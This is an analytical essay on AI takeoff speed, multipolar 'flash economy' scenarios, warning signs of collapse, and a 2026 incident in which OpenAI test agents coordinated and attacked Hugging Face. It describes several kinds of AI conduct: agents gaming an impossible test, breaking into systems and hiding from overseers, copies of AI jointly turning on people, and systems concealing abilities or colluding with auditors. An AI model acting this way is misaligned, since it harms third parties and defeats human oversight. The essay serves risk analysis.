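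This calculation leaves out leaks. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, which benefits its rivals equally. Spies, departing employees and hackers would spread some of the remaining 10 percent. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled it out.

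Secrecy also has drawbacks. A company that keeps its best AI to itself gives up revenue that could buy more chips, and it may lose access to technology that others would have traded for it. In a fast-growing economy, a company that refuses to trade could soon be poor compared with those that do. A company known to be in the lead also attracts talent and investment, and it may persuade governments to impose regulations that hinder its rivals.

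Kokotajlo thinks leaks are less of a threat than they were in the Industrial Revolution. Spies then had decades to steal from a whole economy, whereas an AI company might need to keep its secrets for only a few years or months. Espionage also might not speed up as much as research does, since much of it depends on people. Kokotajlo concludes that a decisive lead is probably more likely this time than in the past, but does not know whether these advantages outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

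The leader might not need to be stronger than everyone else combined. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, could gain control of the US military without having to defeat it, by taking over the government through lobbying and political activism that AI makes far more effective.

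### How many copies could act as one

A singleton could form even if no project pulls ahead. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects future advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most other organisations will pay to use that model instead of training their own. Competitors who do train their own will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. If developers use the first model to help build later ones, those models may inherit its goals.

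In that world, either nearly all the systems would share their owners' goals or nearly none would. If none did, the copies could wait for the best moment and turn against people together. Kokotajlo's review describes a similar event as a coup, in which AI systems across society join a new coalition and overturn the old order. Kokotajlo thought at the time that this was perhaps the most plausible catastrophe, but was unsure how to classify it.

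The flash economy could end the same way because its DAOs all grew out of CoinMart's software, but their own experiments might soon have made them less alike.

Similar systems do not always cooperate. Humans are built alike and still fight wars. Companies also train copies of the same base model for different jobs, which could give the copies different goals. Hubinger replies that once a model is capable enough, further training mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. If that is wrong, copies of one model could have as many conflicting interests as different models would.

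### When is a thousand copies one actor?

A thousand copies of an AI system could form a singleton by Bostrom's definition if one agency made the highest-level decisions for all of them. What the copies do when their interests conflict can help show whether such an agency exists.

Imagine that a thousand copies of one model each run a different company, and that every copy wants the world to have as many solar panels as possible. No copy cares which company makes the panels, so each would willingly give all its money to another that could use it better. For most purposes, the thousand companies are one actor, even though they have different names and owners.

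Now suppose that each copy tries to make as much money as possible for its own company. Their goals are worded identically, but "my company" refers to a different company for each copy. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. These copies would compete much as strangers do. They might still form a cartel, but each would leave as soon as leaving became more profitable.

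Even copies with the same goal might find it hard to act together. Copies that work in different places see different evidence, so they may disagree about when to act. They would need a way to settle disagreements, and either a way to communicate or a signal they could all recognise. If people could keep the copies from contacting one another, coordination might be harder.

One practical test of whether an owner is dealing with one party or many is whether a copy would accept a reward for reporting the other copies' plans. The copies are many parties if any of them would accept, and one party if all of them would refuse any offer. The test is far from perfect, because a copy that was hiding its aims could pretend to accept.

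Rivals that began with separate goals might also become a singleton over time, if they created an authority that could enforce agreements among them and that nobody could challenge. The three DAOs that divide the Earth in Critch's story do not form a singleton, because each still prepares for war with the others.

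## Does the flash-economy story depend on a fast takeoff?

Critch's three DAOs never merge, so the story stays multipolar to the end. But each becomes far more capable than any human company in about a year. A sceptic could say that this is just a fast takeoff involving several systems, and that having several doesn't make it faster.

The objection is strong because the new abilities appear so early. By day 90, many DAOs can predict human institutions very reliably and are running their own AI research, and within six months they are designing industrial machines. Without these abilities, the firms would be ordinary brokers, however many there were. Any single firm with them would soon be rich and powerful, whether or not it had rivals.

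The flash-economy timetable is fast even compared with the story of a self-improving laboratory. In the example where r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the laboratory has not yet doubled the quality of its software by day 90. By then the DAOs, which start with free software and rented computers, can outguess the stock market. They could speed up their research by renting more computers, but so could established AI companies, which start with more money and more researchers.

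Clarke and Martin describe the flash economy as a multipolar version of the brain in a box, in which abilities grow faster than ever before but slowly enough for several systems to share them. If they are right, a flash economy cannot be more likely than a fast takeoff, and people who don't expect a fast takeoff have no separate reason to worry about a flash economy.

### Which steps need a jump in ability?

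Clarke and Martin use "jump" to mean a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, much faster than past progress would suggest. Some steps of Critch's story could happen without one.

| Step in the story | Speed it depends on | Without a jump in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of DAOs start from free software by day 60 | Interaction | Survives |
| Many DAOs predict markets and institutions by day 90 | Capability | Fails |
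| DAOs leak true information to win deals, and others copy the tactic | Interaction | Survives, with less well-aimed leaks |
| DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company by day 150 | Interaction and capability | Probably takes years |
| DAOs design most of their own industrial machines within six months | Capability | Fails |
| Builders finish 10,000 houses a day | Build-out | Survives if someone pays |
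| Output reaches 100,000 houses a day by month 12 | Build-out and capability | Takes longer |
| DAOs make the nuclear-armed countries disarm | Capability | Fails |
| Factories copy themselves across the planet | Build-out and capability | Fails |
| People depend on the DAOs too much to shut them down | All three | Possible, but over years |

The remaining steps are mostly those in which DAOs spread, trade and imitate one another. These steps make the story multipolar, but they don't give the DAOs enough power to resist a government. Without the disarmament, the self-copying factories and machines of their own, the DAOs would be companies that a court could close.

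If an early step in the story fails, it also undermines later steps that seem plausible on their own. Building 10,000 houses a day takes no superhuman skill, since human carpenters do the work at first. But the DAO that pays them got rich by predicting stock prices, and it could not afford to give houses away if it earned only brokerage commissions.

The deals with almost every major company are harder to judge. A free and useful service can spread quickly without superhuman persuasion, but some companies would want months of legal review, and others would refuse. In the story, the DAOs overcome this reluctance partly by leaking information, and they understand institutions well enough to know which leaks will work. Without that understanding, they might still win over most companies, but more slowly, on the timescale of the production web.

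### Fast reactions without better AI

Suppose the DAOs never become more capable than they were on day 1, but still act and react as quickly as software can. They would keep finding customers, arranging deals and copying one another's successful tactics. Trade might even keep getting faster, because a company can speed up without better AI by asking people for approval less often. Critch expects competition to push company boards into letting their AI managers act with less human approval.

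The danger in such an economy would be a cascade, in which one DAO's failure causes others to fail. Suppose that each DAO that cancels its orders leads 1.2 others, on average, to cancel theirs. After 38 rounds, about a thousand times as many DAOs would be cancelling as in the first round. If people took a day to make each decision, this would take 38 days, and somebody would probably step in. If software took a minute, it would take 38 minutes, and people would lose the time to act even though the DAOs were no more intelligent.

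The harm would depend on what the DAOs controlled. A cascade among brokers could bankrupt companies and empty shops, but people could return to older ways of trading, and the DAOs wouldn't be capable enough to stop them. A cascade among weapons could be much worse, as in Critch's flash war, where neither country's system has to be superintelligent at the start or improve during the war. A fast multipolar failure can therefore happen without a fast takeoff. A flash economy can't happen this way, because its DAOs have to outwit and outbuild governments.

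There is one exception. CoinMart might have spent ten years slowly developing programs that could already do on day 1 everything the DAOs do by the end of the story, and then given them away. The world might then change about as quickly as Critch describes, even if the programs never improved after their release. People outside the company would experience a jump even though AI had progressed gradually. But CoinMart would have to stay far ahead of its rivals for years, in secret, and then give its lead away to everyone.

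### One owner instead of many

Suppose abilities grow as quickly as in the original story, but CoinMart keeps the software to itself. Its agents predict the stock market by day 90, and the profits pay for the research, the machines and the houses. CoinMart might well move faster than Critch's DAOs, because it would not duplicate research or bid against itself for materials. By the end of the second year, the company or its AI would have a decisive strategic advantage.

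This is a fast singleton failure that starts in a marketplace instead of a laboratory. It supports the objection because the story's speed depends largely on the jump in ability, not on the rivals.

Rivalry among the DAOs does not necessarily help to cause the jump. They do research to beat one another, which probably would make each of them try harder, but dozens of small research programmes that keep secrets from one another could easily be slower than one large programme with the same computers.

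The number of DAOs matters more for whether anyone can prevent the catastrophe. A government that learned of CoinMart's plans on day 60 could raid one company. In the original story, the government would have to find dozens of DAOs running on code that anybody can copy.

### Slow growth and a sudden shock

A sudden catastrophe can also follow years of slow AI progress, without an intelligence explosion. In a scenario Christiano described in 2019, companies and governments gradually hand over more of their work to AI systems, some of which have picked up goals of their own in training. These systems behave well at first because people would otherwise shut them down. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction. This makes the disruption worse and puts other systems in conditions their training did not prepare them for, so they malfunction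 too. Afterwards, people cannot take back control from the systems that act to keep it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes more generally between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which gradually weaken markets, governments and people's trust in one another. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one institution to the next, causing an irreversible collapse.

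The example of the cancelled orders shows how slow change can end suddenly. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, one failure leads to two in total, counting itself. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and at 0.99 to a hundred. Once the average passes 1, a cascade can keep growing until there is little left that can fail. The average might rise from 0.5 to 0.99 over ten years as a society's companies come to rely on one another's AI systems, with breakdowns becoming larger but still manageable. A small further increase could then make an ordinary shock ruinous.

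A collapse of this kind doesn't require a fast takeoff, and it could do far more damage than a cascade among simple brokers. The catastrophe is fast if measured from the shock, taking days or months, but it takes years if measured from the first harms. Clarke and Martin therefore put Christiano's version among the slow scenarios. Governments would have had those years to make the economy less dependent on systems that could fail together.

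Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is also broader than multipolar failure. People could cause many of the early harms by misusing AI, and the final shock need not involve AI. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so a government can't yet use the hypothesis to judge how close its country is to collapse. It is also hard to see why the collapse would be permanent, since societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions. In Christiano's version, it would be permanent because the surviving AI systems would resist recovery. But they would have to be very capable to succeed, even if they had gained their capabilities gradually.

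### The narrow window

A flash economy has to be fast enough to outrun governments and slow enough for rivals to keep up. Let D be the time a new ability takes to spread from its inventor to rivals, T the time it takes to turn that ability into a position nobody can dislodge, and G the time governments need to respond effectively. A flash economy requires that

D < T < G

If T is shorter than D, the inventor wins before anyone has copied the invention, and the result is a singleton. If T is longer than G, governments have time to step in, but competition between countries may stop them, as in the production web.

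Suppose rivals need four months to copy a breakthrough and governments need 18 months to respond. A takeoff that lasted a year would give rivals time to copy the breakthrough but end before governments could respond, while one that lasted three months would probably produce a singleton. If secrecy stretched the copying time to a year and an alarmed government could act within six months, no takeoff would be both long enough for rivals to copy the breakthrough and too short for the government to respond.

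Publishing the software makes the window much wider, because D falls almost to zero. The giveaway on day 1 is therefore one of the most important events in Critch's story. Clarke and Martin likewise point out that unless somebody leaks or shares the breakthroughs quickly, one group will monopolise them and gain a decisive advantage.

The DAOs start out equal but may not stay that way. Most of them begin their own experiments within a week, and each has good reason to keep its discoveries secret. If r is above 1, small differences can grow into large ones, as they did for the two laboratories that started three months apart. By year two of Critch's story, one of the three factory-building DAOs is expanding faster than the others, and their agreement to divide the planet may be all that keeps it from winning.

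The self-copying factories make such a balance very easy to upset. Their number multiplies by six each day, so a DAO has six times as many factories as one that starts a day later, and 216 times as many as one that starts three days later. The three DAOs must all start within about nine hours of one another to keep the largest from having more than twice as many factories as the smallest. If the factories doubled only once a year, a three-day head start would give a DAO less than 1 percent more factories.

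The flash economy needs a fast takeoff to outpace governments, but a faster takeoff makes a world of many rivals less likely. A fast takeoff with many rivals is still possible, because free software, leaks and treaties could keep several DAOs competitive. But these are extra conditions that the singleton story does not need.

The singleton story also makes a demanding assumption, that one system can seize control starting from almost nothing. In Martin's analysis, written with Clarke's help, slower scenarios depend less on the AI's abilities and more on how human institutions behave. They need a reason for people to keep deploying dangerous systems for years, usually strong competitive pressure. The flash economy lies between the singleton story and these slower scenarios. Its DAOs could not take over on the day of their release, but they have about a year in which customers enjoy free goods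 and governments hesitate to interfere.

### Does the exact speed matter?

Critch holds that competitive pressure to produce could arise at any speed, as it does in the slower production web story. He took no position on the exact speed of the flash economy story.

This is a good defence of multipolar failure in general, but it leaves out much of what is distinctive about the flash economy. If the same events took ten years, there would be elections, court cases and new laws in that time. People might still fail to change course, as they do in the production web, but they would have had time to. A government that had planned only for a sudden catastrophe might then spend its money on emergency powers when it needed a treaty.

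### Could a group leap ahead when no member does?

A more promising reply to the objection is that the number of agents could itself cause the jump. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, develops this idea as the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". The hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, first appears in a group of agents that each fall short of it.

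In one of the paper's examples, a group of agents analyses a company's finances and writes a report that no single agent could produce. The lead agent asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The lead agent then combines their work into a summary.

Coordinating existing specialist agents could produce a large, sudden gain. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A generalist that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes about 11 percent of its jobs. If an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, instead sends each step to a specialist that gets it right 98 percent of the time, the group completes about 82 percent. The specialists may have existed for months, so the success rate could rise more than sevenfold on the day the orchestrator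 arrives, without any of them improving.

The transition to a patchwork AGI could be gradual, as agents accumulate skills, or sudden, if a person or an automated process introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing up tasks and choosing tools. The network might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could buy or borrow one another's skills directly.

How soon this happens depends partly on how easily businesses can use agents. Electricity and information technology lowered measured productivity at first, while companies reorganised around them, and agents might do the same. But developers are already creating shared protocols that let agents communicate and use one another's tools. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that if these protocols made it almost free to replace a worker with an agent, they could lead to "hyper-adoption", in which the network grows more complex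 faster than people can build safeguards for it.

The flash-economy story could well describe a fast takeoff, because it makes little difference whether the new intelligence belongs to one program or ten thousand. If a network of agents went from human-level to superintelligent in days, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition, even though no laboratory had seen one of its own models improve suddenly. If the change took months, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate, but institutions would still have too little time to adapt.

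The answer is less certain under Christiano's economic definition. Suppose that AI can replace human work one for one and that its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from one to three times human output. But by the start of that year, the economy has already doubled over the previous four years, through a little ordinary growth and a rise in AI output from about 1 percent to 100 percent of human output. This takeoff therefore counts as slow. A patchwork would probably count as fast only if its output more than tripled each year.

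So even under the patchwork hypothesis, the flash-economy story still depends on a jump in ability. But the hypothesis weakens the claim that having many systems adds nothing to the speed, because the jump it describes happens only when many agents with different skills start working together. Critch's DAOs improve mainly through their own research, so a patchwork version would be a somewhat different story, though DAOs that hired one another's specialists might get a similar result.

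However, the specialists' abilities limit how much better organisation can help. In the ten-step example, the group reaches 82 percent and then stops improving until someone builds better specialists. If no agent can do one of the steps, the group has to hire a person, as the DAOs hire carpenters, or leave the job unfinished. Orchestration alone might turn today's specialists into something like a very efficient company, but it is less clear that it could produce a group able to disarm the nuclear powers.

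A patchwork might also stop being multipolar. If one orchestrator came to direct most of the network and nobody could challenge it, the result would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if thousands of separately owned agents did the work.

### How likely do people think it is?

The available estimates all cover more than the flash economy. In 2021 Critch put the probability of multipolar failure at 10 percent or more, compared with about 3 percent for unipolar failure. The multipolar figure includes slow cases like the production web as well as fast ones, so readers can't infer from it how likely Critch considered a catastrophe within a year or two.

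Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which leading researchers in AI safety and governance attributed about half of existential catastrophes caused by AI to three scenarios combined. These were the brain in a box and two of Christiano's stories, one about cascading failures and the other about a gradual loss of control to systems that pursue easily measured targets, such as fewer reported crimes. The remaining half covers the flash economy and every other way that AI could cause such a catastrophe. These shares assume that a catastrophe happens, so they are not directly comparable with Critch's probabilities.

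If the flash economy needs a fast takeoff, it can't be more likely than a fast takeoff. Christiano first put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent, using the economic definition, and later raised it to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of the later estimate was for takeoffs close to the line between slow and fast, and Christiano gave much more abrupt ones less than 10 percent. Only some of these takeoffs would also leave several rivals in place.

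*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on the harm that 24 kinds of AI risk might do over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. One category was multi-agent risk, which includes conflict and collusion among agents, cascading failures, selection pressures and new security weaknesses. Experts rated only risks they were familiar with, and 109 of them listed multi-agent risk among their areas of expertise.

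On average, the experts gave every category more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophic harm, even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five categories stayed above 10 percent, and multi-agent risk was not one of them, so its average estimate was between about 5 and 10 percent.

This looks similar to Critch's estimate, but the threshold for a catastrophe is far lower. Any loss of more than $100 billion counts, so a severe market crash caused by trading agents could qualify without threatening anyone's survival. The figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

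The experts' written comments are more useful on speed. One expected many narrow agents, each pursuing a goal such as profit, to do a lot of smaller-scale economic and social damage within five years, and thought this more likely than trouble from a single superintelligence. Another was less worried about a sudden takeoff of the first AGI than about large numbers of agents that coordinate and divide up work faster than people can supervise them. But that expert expected this danger to come after AI had reached the level of AGI or beyond, so the agents would still have to be very capable, even if they became so gradually.

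## Which of the two would give more warning?

If agents can coordinate faster than people can supervise them, as one of those experts feared, much depends on how early people would notice trouble. A warning can fail because there is no sign of trouble, because nobody understands the sign, or because the people who understand it do nothing.

| | Many AI-run units | One self-improving system |
|---|---|---|
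| Is there a sign? | Probably many, because the units work in public and small failures should come before large ones | Faster research and worrying test results, unless the system hides them |
| Can anyone read it? | Difficult, because the evidence is scattered and the early effects look good | Possible inside the laboratory, very difficult outside it |
| Will anyone act on it? | Many people would have to agree, and most of them are profiting | One company could stop, but might lose its lead |

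### Evidence in public view

A flash economy begins in public, with CoinMart announcing its software on day 1 and anyone able to watch developers build DAOs with it. Some DAOs would be less capable than others, so people should see clumsy attempts at manipulation before skilful ones. One DAO might leak an obviously forged document and end up in court weeks before its rivals learn which leaks work.

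But most of the early effects look good. Companies that save money through a DAO and families with free houses have no reason to complain. People who notice something odd see only a small part of it. A bank sees unusual payments, a town council receives an application for a heavily fenced factory, and a newspaper loses readers to a website with no named owner. Each has an innocent explanation, and nobody is responsible for connecting them.

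Even public evidence may go unexplained for months. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June 2026, partly to share answers to their tasks. Independent researchers published the evidence on 4 September, more than two months after the last of those edits.

### How to recognise a capable group

A laboratory can test whether a single system has reached general intelligence. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that a patchwork AGI, made up of many agents with different skills, may have no clear moment of arrival, and suggests several signs to look for instead.

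The most direct sign is a group that routinely completes tasks none of its members can complete alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general intelligence. Evaluators could not test every possible group in advance, since even twenty agents can form more than a million groups. They would have to find the groups that actually form, then compare each group's results with those of its members working alone.

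Evaluators could also track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and how often new partnerships lead to new abilities. If groups improve gradually, no single result will mark the arrival of AGI, and the rate of improvement may be more informative than any threshold.

A map of which agents communicate with which might help too. A cluster of agents that stays together and exchanges a lot of data could be working as a lasting "intelligence core". But a carmaker and its regular suppliers would look much the same on the map. Investigators could use it to decide where to look, but they would still have to find out what the agents were doing.

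All this requires access to the records of many companies, which would have commercial reasons to refuse. It also requires frequent measurement, because a group that forms in an afternoon could finish its work before the next monthly survey.

### What one laboratory could see

A laboratory with a self-improving system has most of the evidence in one place. It can run the same tests on each new version and measure how fast its research is moving, as Anthropic and METR have done. A few people could understand the results, and the head of the company could order a halt the same day.

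But a system like Alex, the hypothetical model described earlier, would pass the safety tests whatever its goals were. Research speed is harder to fake, because a system that deliberately works slowly also delays the improvements it needs. It could avoid that delay only by improving a copy of itself elsewhere, as in Yudkowsky's example.

However, fast research shows only that a system is becoming powerful, not what its goals are. The laboratory also wants faster research, so its managers might welcome the clearest sign of danger as a success, much as the public welcomes free houses in Critch's story.

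Weaker systems might reveal the danger first. A system that tries to hide its abilities before it is good at hiding them will probably get caught. That would be a valuable warning if the laboratory investigated why the system was hiding them. If the laboratory only trained the system until testers stopped catching it, the next version might have the same goals and hide them better.

### When repairs make things worse

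Martin uses "hackability" to mean how easily people can correct an AI's misbehaviour through small, repeated fixes, such as adding a sensor, supervising the AI more closely or changing what training rewards. Martin argues that in slow scenarios the danger is greatest when hackability is moderate, rather than when such fixes never work.

The most dangerous problems are those that patches fix only for a while. Each successful repair makes people more confident, so they deploy more systems and give them more control. Then the systems become too capable for the repairs to work, by which time a great deal depends on them. Problems that can always be fixed are less dangerous because people can correct each one as it appears and end up with safe AI. If fixes never work, early systems will keep causing accidents, and people will probably slow down before the systems become powerful enough to take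 over.

In one of Christiano's scenarios, for example, an automated factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports an excellent quarter without matching revenue. The owners discover the fraud and improve the audit. This fixes the problem they found, but also gives the factory a reason to find a fraud that the new audit will miss.

Patching hardly matters in a fast scenario because there is so little time for it. Suppose it takes two months to notice a fault, design a repair and install it everywhere. A slow takeover lasting five years would leave time for 30 rounds of repair, while a fast one lasting three months would leave time for one. A system that becomes superintelligent within weeks could do so before even one repair was finished, leaving no time to correct unacceptable goals.

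The faults in a flash economy might be fairly easy to repair, but people would still have to apply the repair to every DAO. Some owners would refuse because the faulty version made more money, and some DAOs would go unnoticed.

Warning shots can also do harm. Martin imagines a series of accidents in which an AI adviser misleads a government into adopting terrible policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Each accident gives a clearer warning than the last but leaves people less able to respond.

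### Slow recovery as a sign of collapse

Ecologists have developed a statistical warning sign that might reveal an approaching collapse even if nobody understood its cause. Many systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. For example, a pond that once cleared within days of a storm might start to take weeks.

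Slow recovery shows up in ordinary measurements. Each measurement becomes more like the one before it, which *Hidden early-warning signals in scale-free networks* describes as an increase in the system's short-term memory. The measurements also vary more widely, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* gives the standard formula. Let x be how far a system is from its normal state, α the rate at which it recovers and σ the size of the random disturbances. Then

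dx = −αx dt + σ dW

where dW is random noise. The variance of x is σ²/(2α), and the correlation between measurements taken a time τ apart is e^(−ατ). As α falls towards zero, both of them rise.

In the earlier example of cancelled orders, suppose each company that cancels causes R others, on average, to cancel a day later. After a small shock, the number of cancellations then falls each day to R times the previous day's number, so α = −ln R.

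| Further cancellations caused by each one (R) | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation from one day to the next | Variance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 days | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 0.99 | 69 |

A regulator who saw these figures rise over several years could infer that the network was becoming fragile, without knowing which company depended on which. The method has worked in at least one realistic test, described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and compared it with an untouched lake next to it. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. A regulator watching the world economy would have no second economy to compare it with.

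### Why the sign often fails

The method produces many false alarms and also misses real dangers. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. Looking back at past disasters can make the method seem better than it is. In the simulations in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), some populations collapsed by chance, with no tipping point approaching, and their records could show the same pattern as a true warning. A researcher who studied only the collapses would count these patterns as successful warnings.

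In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models of a honeybee colony slow down as the death rate of foraging bees nears a critical level. They then simulated records of up to 10,000 days, about 27 years, and found that reliable detection needed longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, the warning pattern did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better but was still a weak predictor. Stock markets have also crashed without slowing down first, although *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* suggests that rising variability might still be a useful sign in markets.

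Some collapses don't involve the gradual loss of stability that the method detects. A large enough shock can make even a stable system collapse. In rate-induced tipping, which *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) analyses, a system that could have adapted to a slow change fails to keep up with a fast one. The flash economy may be closer to this kind of collapse, because courts and regulators could adjust to DAOs over ten years but have only one year. The method might still give some warning, since variance and correlation rise beforehand in one standard model of rate-induced tipping.

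Faster change also shortens the warning. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) examined a system in which heat can set off powerful sound waves, and found that the warning time fell as an inverse power of the rate at which conditions changed. If the exponent were 1, a change ten times faster would leave a tenth of the warning time.

High interaction speed alone could make the sign easier to measure. When R is 0.99 and each round of cancellations takes a day, a regulator sees only about five halvings a year. If each round takes a minute, the regulator sees about 20 a day. The method would therefore suit an economy of fast software whose connections change slowly, such as one that builds up over a decade towards a sudden collapse. It suits the flash economy much less well, because new connections form there within weeks. It would probably reveal nothing about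 a single system that was waiting for the right moment to turn on its makers, since a plan can change without any loss of stability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately. Roughly a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

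The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents made contact on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after a pause |
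| 8 | An agent sets up the main message board, and more than 50 others join within hours |
| 9 | A coordinator begins assigning work to other agents, and some agents start looking for Hugging Face login details |
| 10 | An agent finds working login details and shares them with the others |
| 11 | Agents break in, and hundreds more join the attack |
| 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stop |
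| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19–20 | OpenAI investigates an alert about its own systems and finds the connection |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the main model and related ones |

The agents were trying to get passing scores on their impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had set up no check of how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

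According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs unexpectedly. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, so it isn't clear how long it would otherwise have lasted.

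Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the attack together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed work on to others. Testing one agent by itself would have revealed little of this.

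### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were communicating. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy activity caused an outage on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of part of the research system. OpenAI took that part offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to communicate. This is close to the pattern Martin describes, in which fixing the fault people have found gives them enough confidence to continue.

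OpenAI's report states that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that point. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the discovery on 20 July that OpenAI's agents might have attacked Hugging Face. All the evidence was inside one company, which is supposed to be the great advantage of watching a single laboratory, but different teams held different parts of it.

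The amount of evidence was another obstacle. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. Its first attempts failed because commercial AI models refused to examine the attack material, so it switched to an open model running on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. People may have to trust AI systems to explain the next warning if they want to understand it in time.

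### One actor or many?

In some ways, the attack resembled a multipolar failure. The agents began with separate tasks and no common leader. They divided up the work and developed rules for settling conflicts, but sometimes still interfered with one another. No particular agent was essential at the start, since another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one but attracted fewer users. When the founder of the main board was running short of computing budget, it handed its work to an agent with more. This looks a lot like Critch's robust agent-agnostic process, although activity fell sharply once the coordinators and many other agents stopped.

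However, about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did. We would expect this if the copies formed a single party, though nobody had offered them a reward for reporting the others.

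The agents' sacrifices are weaker evidence of unity than they seem. The agents that risked their own tasks often had little chance of passing anyway. Recruiters also sometimes put considerable pressure on them, and copies that cared only about the group would not have needed much persuading.

The attack was perhaps closest to a coalition of similar agents, which is one way a singleton could form. The evidence was scattered, as it would be in a multipolar failure. But a single company owned all the agents and could have stopped them with one decision, whereas the flash economy has no single owner who could do that.

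### Did anyone act?

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an open secret that AI developers had long expected something like this attack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new, and asks why this one got so much attention. One likely reason is that it had an identifiable victim outside the company. People could also easily see how serious it was, since it would have been a serious crime if a human had done it.

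The response was quick by political standards. According to 80,000 Hours, 1,386 AI company employees asked the US government for tools to slow down automated AI research in an open letter published a week after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. By mid-September, members of Congress had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and opened a Senate investigation, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said AI companies should slow down. More than 100 companies also signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven attacks, but the call contained no binding commitments.

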